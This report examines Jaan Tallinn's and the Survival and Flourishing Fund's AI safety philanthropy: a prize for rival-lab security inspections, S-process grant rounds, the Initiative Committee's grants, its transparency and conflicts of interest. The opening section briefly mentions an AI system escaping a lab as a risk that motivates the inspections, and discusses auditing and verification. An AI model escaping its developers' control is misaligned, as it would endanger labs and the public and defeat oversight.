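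Only non-governmental bodies can win the prize, as 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reported for the Chinese news site DoNews. Each inspection involves three parties:

- An independent supervisor with expertise in auditing AI starts the inspection and takes main responsibility for it, acting in the public interest.
- A rival frontier lab works for the supervisor as a contractor. It provides extra experts, computing power and AI systems, so that the inspection can go wider and deeper.
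- The inspected lab agrees to take part, to improve its security and to build trust in those improvements.

Two labs inspecting each other counts as two inspections, and each needs a supervisor. One argument for involving rivals is that they have the right skills and equipment. Another is that they are at risk themselves because, according to 杨, an AI system that escapes or is stolen from one lab could endanger the other labs as well as the public.

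A lab may not want a competitor's staff to see its models and security systems. Researchers are working on ways to check claims about an AI system without full access to it. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, both of which Tallinn has funded, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss this in May 2026. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes sessions on methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such methods might reduce what a rival learns during an inspection, but looking for unknown weaknesses usually requires more access than checking a specific claim.

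Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the labs had separately agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The labs hire these auditors themselves, whereas the supervisor initiates an ISPA inspection and hires a lab to help.

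Both arrangements rely on private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology has questioned whether that is the best approach, arguing that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private system. Tallinn's prize excludes government bodies, so it depends on a private supervisor getting the labs to cooperate.

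## Why do some gifts bypass the S-process, and what does that cost?

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have given two reasons for making grants outside the S-process. In 2022, Tallinn wrote that the S-process might not be able to handle all the money he had to give. In 2024, SFF set up the Initiative Committee to pursue its own ideas without waiting for applications. Neither reason explains every gift. Other likely reasons are speed, unusual recipients and closer control, but these are guesses from the pattern of grants.

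### Capacity

In his overview for 2021, posted in April 2022, Tallinn left a charitable project out of that year's total. He wrote that he would probably count it later if the price of ether held, because "SFF's s-process alone can't handle such amount". He apparently meant the amount of his pledge, which rose with the price. If ether's lowest price in a year had been $3,000, he would have owed 20,000 × $3,000 = $60 million, about three times what SFF's two rounds distributed in 2021.

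The price fell instead, and Tallinn apparently met his much smaller 2022 commitment without needing the project. He does not identify the project in any of his three later overviews. He may have included it in a later total without saying so, or he may never have counted it.

In 2021 the rounds were short of good applicants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who later received $200,000 from the committee, was a recommender in the second round that year. He thought the panel had too much money for the number of promising applicants, and that any one recommender given the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it.

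Since then the rounds have grown a lot, often well past the estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published beforehand:

| Round | SFF's estimate | SFF's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $9M–$10M | $9.8M |
| 2021, second half | $8M–$12M | $9.6M |
| 2023, first half | $10M | $21M |
| 2024, main round | $5M–$15M | $19.9M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.9M |
| 2026, main round | $14M–$28M | $63.6M |

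SFF also published lists of further funding opportunities for other donors after its 2024 and 2025 rounds. The 2025 list, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, contains recommendations "beyond the funding level provided by Jaan Tallinn". So by the time the committee was making grants, the rounds had more uses for money than Tallinn was funding. Capacity is therefore a poor reason for bypassing the S-process in 2024, though it is a believable one for 2021.

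The recommenders' time may still be a limit, because a round can pay out $60 million without giving them enough time to judge the grants well. In late 2021, the panel held four meetings of several hours each and spent many more hours reading applications. Mowshowitz felt that even this was too little time for $9.6 million.

### The committee's own initiatives

The Initiative Committee consists of Tallinn, two SFF advisers and, at any one time, two to five voters whose names are secret. The advisers are Andrew Critch, who set up SFF, and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer who led development of a cryptocurrency exchange. After a discussion, the voters can vote to approve or disapprove a grant or project.

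The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't say how many votes a grant needs, or whether Tallinn and the advisers also vote. The vote is probably a weaker check than it sounds, since Tallinn could fund a rejected grant himself.

Although the committee takes no proposals, its members may "sometimes" take inspiration from an email, without promising to read every one.

Tallinn and Critch wrote the committee's priorities, with feedback from others. Tallinn also publishes priorities of his own, which guide the S-process rounds. Some are ways to restrict AI:

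- certification of data centres
- speed limits
- liability laws
- labelling requirements
- veto committees
- off-switches

The rest are more constructive, such as AI that assists human intelligence, AI for healthcare, "positive moralities", and safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

The committee's grants match this list only in part. The $900,000 for prototype FlexHEG devices clearly fits hardware controls, and the devices might also help enforce a speed limit. The Collective Intelligence Project's work on AI constitutions could count as positive moralities. But none of the 28 stated purposes mentions liability, labelling, veto committees or an off-switch, and the money for the Signal Foundation and Our World in Data doesn't obviously match anything on the list. The committee may support more work on restricting AI than it appears to, because groups can spend general support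 on lobbying for restrictions where the law allows.

The committee gives money for groups' general operations and for projects that committee members propose. The second kind is the best reason for having a committee, since nobody can apply to do a project they haven't thought of. Eight of the 28 grants are listed as being for a specific piece of work: four for FlexHEG prototypes, and one each for CatColab, the constitutions project, research relevant to US export controls and Haydn Belfield's scholarship. They total about $2.0 million, or 12 percent of the committee's money. Including HitRecord, whose grants went to a company named for an AI safety project, raises this to 19 percent. Some of these ideas may have come from the recipients, so the share that went to projects committee members proposed could be lower.

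Most of the rest was general support, which the S-process also provides. Seven of the committee's recipients also won money in the main round that year, so the committee can't have funded them as a way to reach people who hadn't applied. They received $5.3 million in general support from the committee, almost a third of everything it gave. These grants were more likely top-ups after a poor result, as may have happened with Lightcone, although the committee's members may also have wanted to commit money before they knew the result.

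### Speed, unusual recipients and control

A round takes months. Applications for the main 2026 round were due on 22 April, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce the results in September. But a Speculation Grant can come as little as a week after the request, so an urgent project doesn't necessarily need the committee.

The main limitation of Speculation Grants is their size. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Speculator typically has a budget of $400,000, although all the Speculators together had about $20 million in early 2025. The largest Speculation Grant in the 2025 round was $520,000. Of the committee's grants, 15 would have fit within one typical budget. The other 13 made up 80 percent of the money, and speed could be a reason those bypassed the S-process. There is little sign that it was, since SFF gives only the year of each grant and most of the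 large ones were for general support.

The committee's grants also save the recipient some work. SFF warns applicants for Speculation Grants that "to get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less," but a group that Tallinn has approached doesn't have to fill in the application form.

Some recipients may also not suit a round. People and companies are hard to pay from a donor-advised fund, but the rounds have supported both. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, with Lightcone as the receiving charity, and $160,000 for a company called Augur. The committee's grants paid directly to individuals and companies came to only about $2.3 million, or 14 percent of its total. Legal form therefore explains little, and it is more plausible that a large organisation such as Signal would never think of applying to a fund for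 human survival.

Some gifts may have gone outside the rounds because Tallinn was contributing to a joint fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Tallinn among the backers of the AI Safety Fund. In late 2023, four AI developers and several philanthropists set up this fund of more than $10 million for safety research, and the Meridian Institute managed it at first. Judging by the name and date, Tallinn's $1 million to Meridian Prime that year may have been his contribution, but this is a guess.

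Closer control is the reason that best fits the committee's grants, although Tallinn already has a lot of control within the rounds. He chooses the panel, decides how far to defer to each recommender, and adjusts the final amounts. In 2021 he chose the panel using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. In a themed round, such as the one on FlexHEGs, he can also choose the subject.

In an S-process round, Tallinn can't give money to somebody who hasn't applied or make the recommenders share his priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders support applications outside those priorities, and they sometimes do. On the committee, Tallinn and Critch write the priorities and the members look for groups to carry them out. Tallinn has even more control over a direct gift because he doesn't have to put it to a vote.

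### What the public loses

The most obvious drawback is that people outside Tallinn's circle can't compete for the committee's money. A small group with a better plan than Mila's had no chance to ask for part of that $4 million, which equaled a fifth of the 2024 main round. SFF's answer is that people with proposals can apply to the rounds. That is reasonable as long as most of the money goes through the rounds, but in 2024 the committee gave nearly as much as the main round did.

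However, an open call can also favour insiders. Mowshowitz complained that reputations and relationships within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, heavily influenced the late-2021 round. Most of the money went to organisations that used the movement's name or were closely linked to it. The committee's list reaches further than the rounds in some ways, since it includes an actor's media company and a messaging app, but it also includes Lightcone, one of the best-connected organisations in the field.

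The voters' anonymity is harder to defend. Anonymity does protect judges from lobbying and lets them turn down a friend's project without risking the friendship. But nine of the twelve recommenders in 2025 agreed to be named, while all of the committee's voters are secret. Outsiders can't check whether the voters know anything about the subjects they vote on, or whether one of them works for a recipient.

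SFF publishes only a short purpose for each committee grant, with no reasons and no vote count. Its explanations of grants from the rounds are hardly longer, but the figures are more informative. In 2025, for instance, the three recommenders on the Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the six on the Main Track accounted for the other $46,000. This shows that the Freedom Track was far keener on the grant than the Main Track. Recommenders may also publish their own scores and notes if they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' privacy.

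Keeping reasons secret may sometimes help the recipient, which might not want the public to read a donor's doubts about its managers. That would justify leaving out some details, but it doesn't explain why SFF couldn't publish a paragraph on why Mila received $4 million.

### Ties between donor and recipient

SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists Tallinn as a board member of the Center for AI Safety in December 2023. The next year, the committee gave the Center $1.3 million and its Action Fund $1 million.

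Tallinn also founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark, whose MIT group received the direct gift of $1,000,000. Critch co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which received $2.1 million of the committee's grants on behalf of Lightcone and Jacob Lagerros. The committee gave Mowshowitz $200,000 in 2024, and in 2025 he was one of the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, where he helped direct money from the donor who had funded that gift.

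None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. Tallinn is giving away his own money, and a board member may know better than a stranger whether an organisation can use more of it. The 2024 panel also recommended $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety, so he wasn't alone in rating it highly. The 2025 panel recommended only $289,000, less than the $433,911 the Center already had from Speculation Grants.

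The rounds have rules for conflicts of interest. In late 2021, the recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't allocate money to that applicant. A Speculator who is also a recommender has no say in SFF's evaluation of their own grants. SFF's description of the committee includes no such rule. Members may well step aside when they have a conflict, but the public can't tell because the voters are anonymous.

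Tallinn's investments are another possible conflict. He was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies that could be inspected under the system his new prize is meant to start. Inspections could delay Anthropic's products or make customers trust them more, so it isn't clear whether he would gain or lose money from them. He has accepted that there is a fair objection to investing in AI while worrying about it, and has said he is open to improving his policy.

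### Problems with the rounds

How much the bypass costs depends on how good the rounds are, and Mowshowitz found several faults in them. One was that they rewarded applicants for asking for too much. In 2021 a recommender described each applicant with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the last dollar that would be useful at all, and the shape of the curve between them. By default the curve was a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *v* and the last useful dollar is number *L*, then the value of the next dollar after *x* dollars is

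*v* × (1 − *x*/*L*).

If a recommender stops giving once the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, the applicant gets *L*/2. A group that can use $200,000 then gets $100,000, but if it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets the full $200,000. Recommenders could correct for this by bending the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't correct enough. SFF was planning to let them draw any declining curve they liked.

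He also thought that the panel mostly screened out applicants for their faults, and that this favoured safe projects with a familiar story about their impact over ambitious ones that would probably fail. He still praised the other recommenders, who he thought took the job seriously and didn't try to game the system.

When a committee chooses both the project and the amount, nobody has a reason to inflate a request, and the committee can fund an odd idea without making it sound conventional. But its members still have the problem of judging people they know, with fewer outsiders to correct them.

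SFF has also changed the rounds since 2021. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), it introduced Freedom and Fairness tracks that year, each with three recommenders, which should bring in more points of view. It also added a simulated recommender that averages the recommenders' curves, giving applicants with broad support a better chance. These changes weaken the case for bypassing the rounds. So does Lightcone Commons, a new programme partly funded by Tallinn that plans to run the S-process four times a year. Its first round was due to take two months from application deadline to results.

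### What happened to the committee after 2024?

SFF's list already includes the 2025 round and the main round of 2026, but it has no committee grants after 2024. If the committee is still making grants, SFF is publishing them far more slowly than grants from the rounds.

The committee may have stopped making grants. SFF announced it with a plan for "some grants" in 2024 and no promise about later years. Tallinn's money in the rounds then rose from $22.6 million in 2024 to $34.3 million in 2025, which could mean he moved the committee's budget back into them. But the rise is weak evidence, because $9.7 million of the 2025 figure was in matching pledges that he might never have to pay.

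There are also signs that the committee continued. SFF still describes it in the present tense and explains how its grants are processed. Some of the $4 million or more that Tallinn gave in early 2025 could have gone through the committee, although Speculation Grants might account for all of it. SFF could settle the matter by adding either the later grants or the date the committee stopped to the committee's page.
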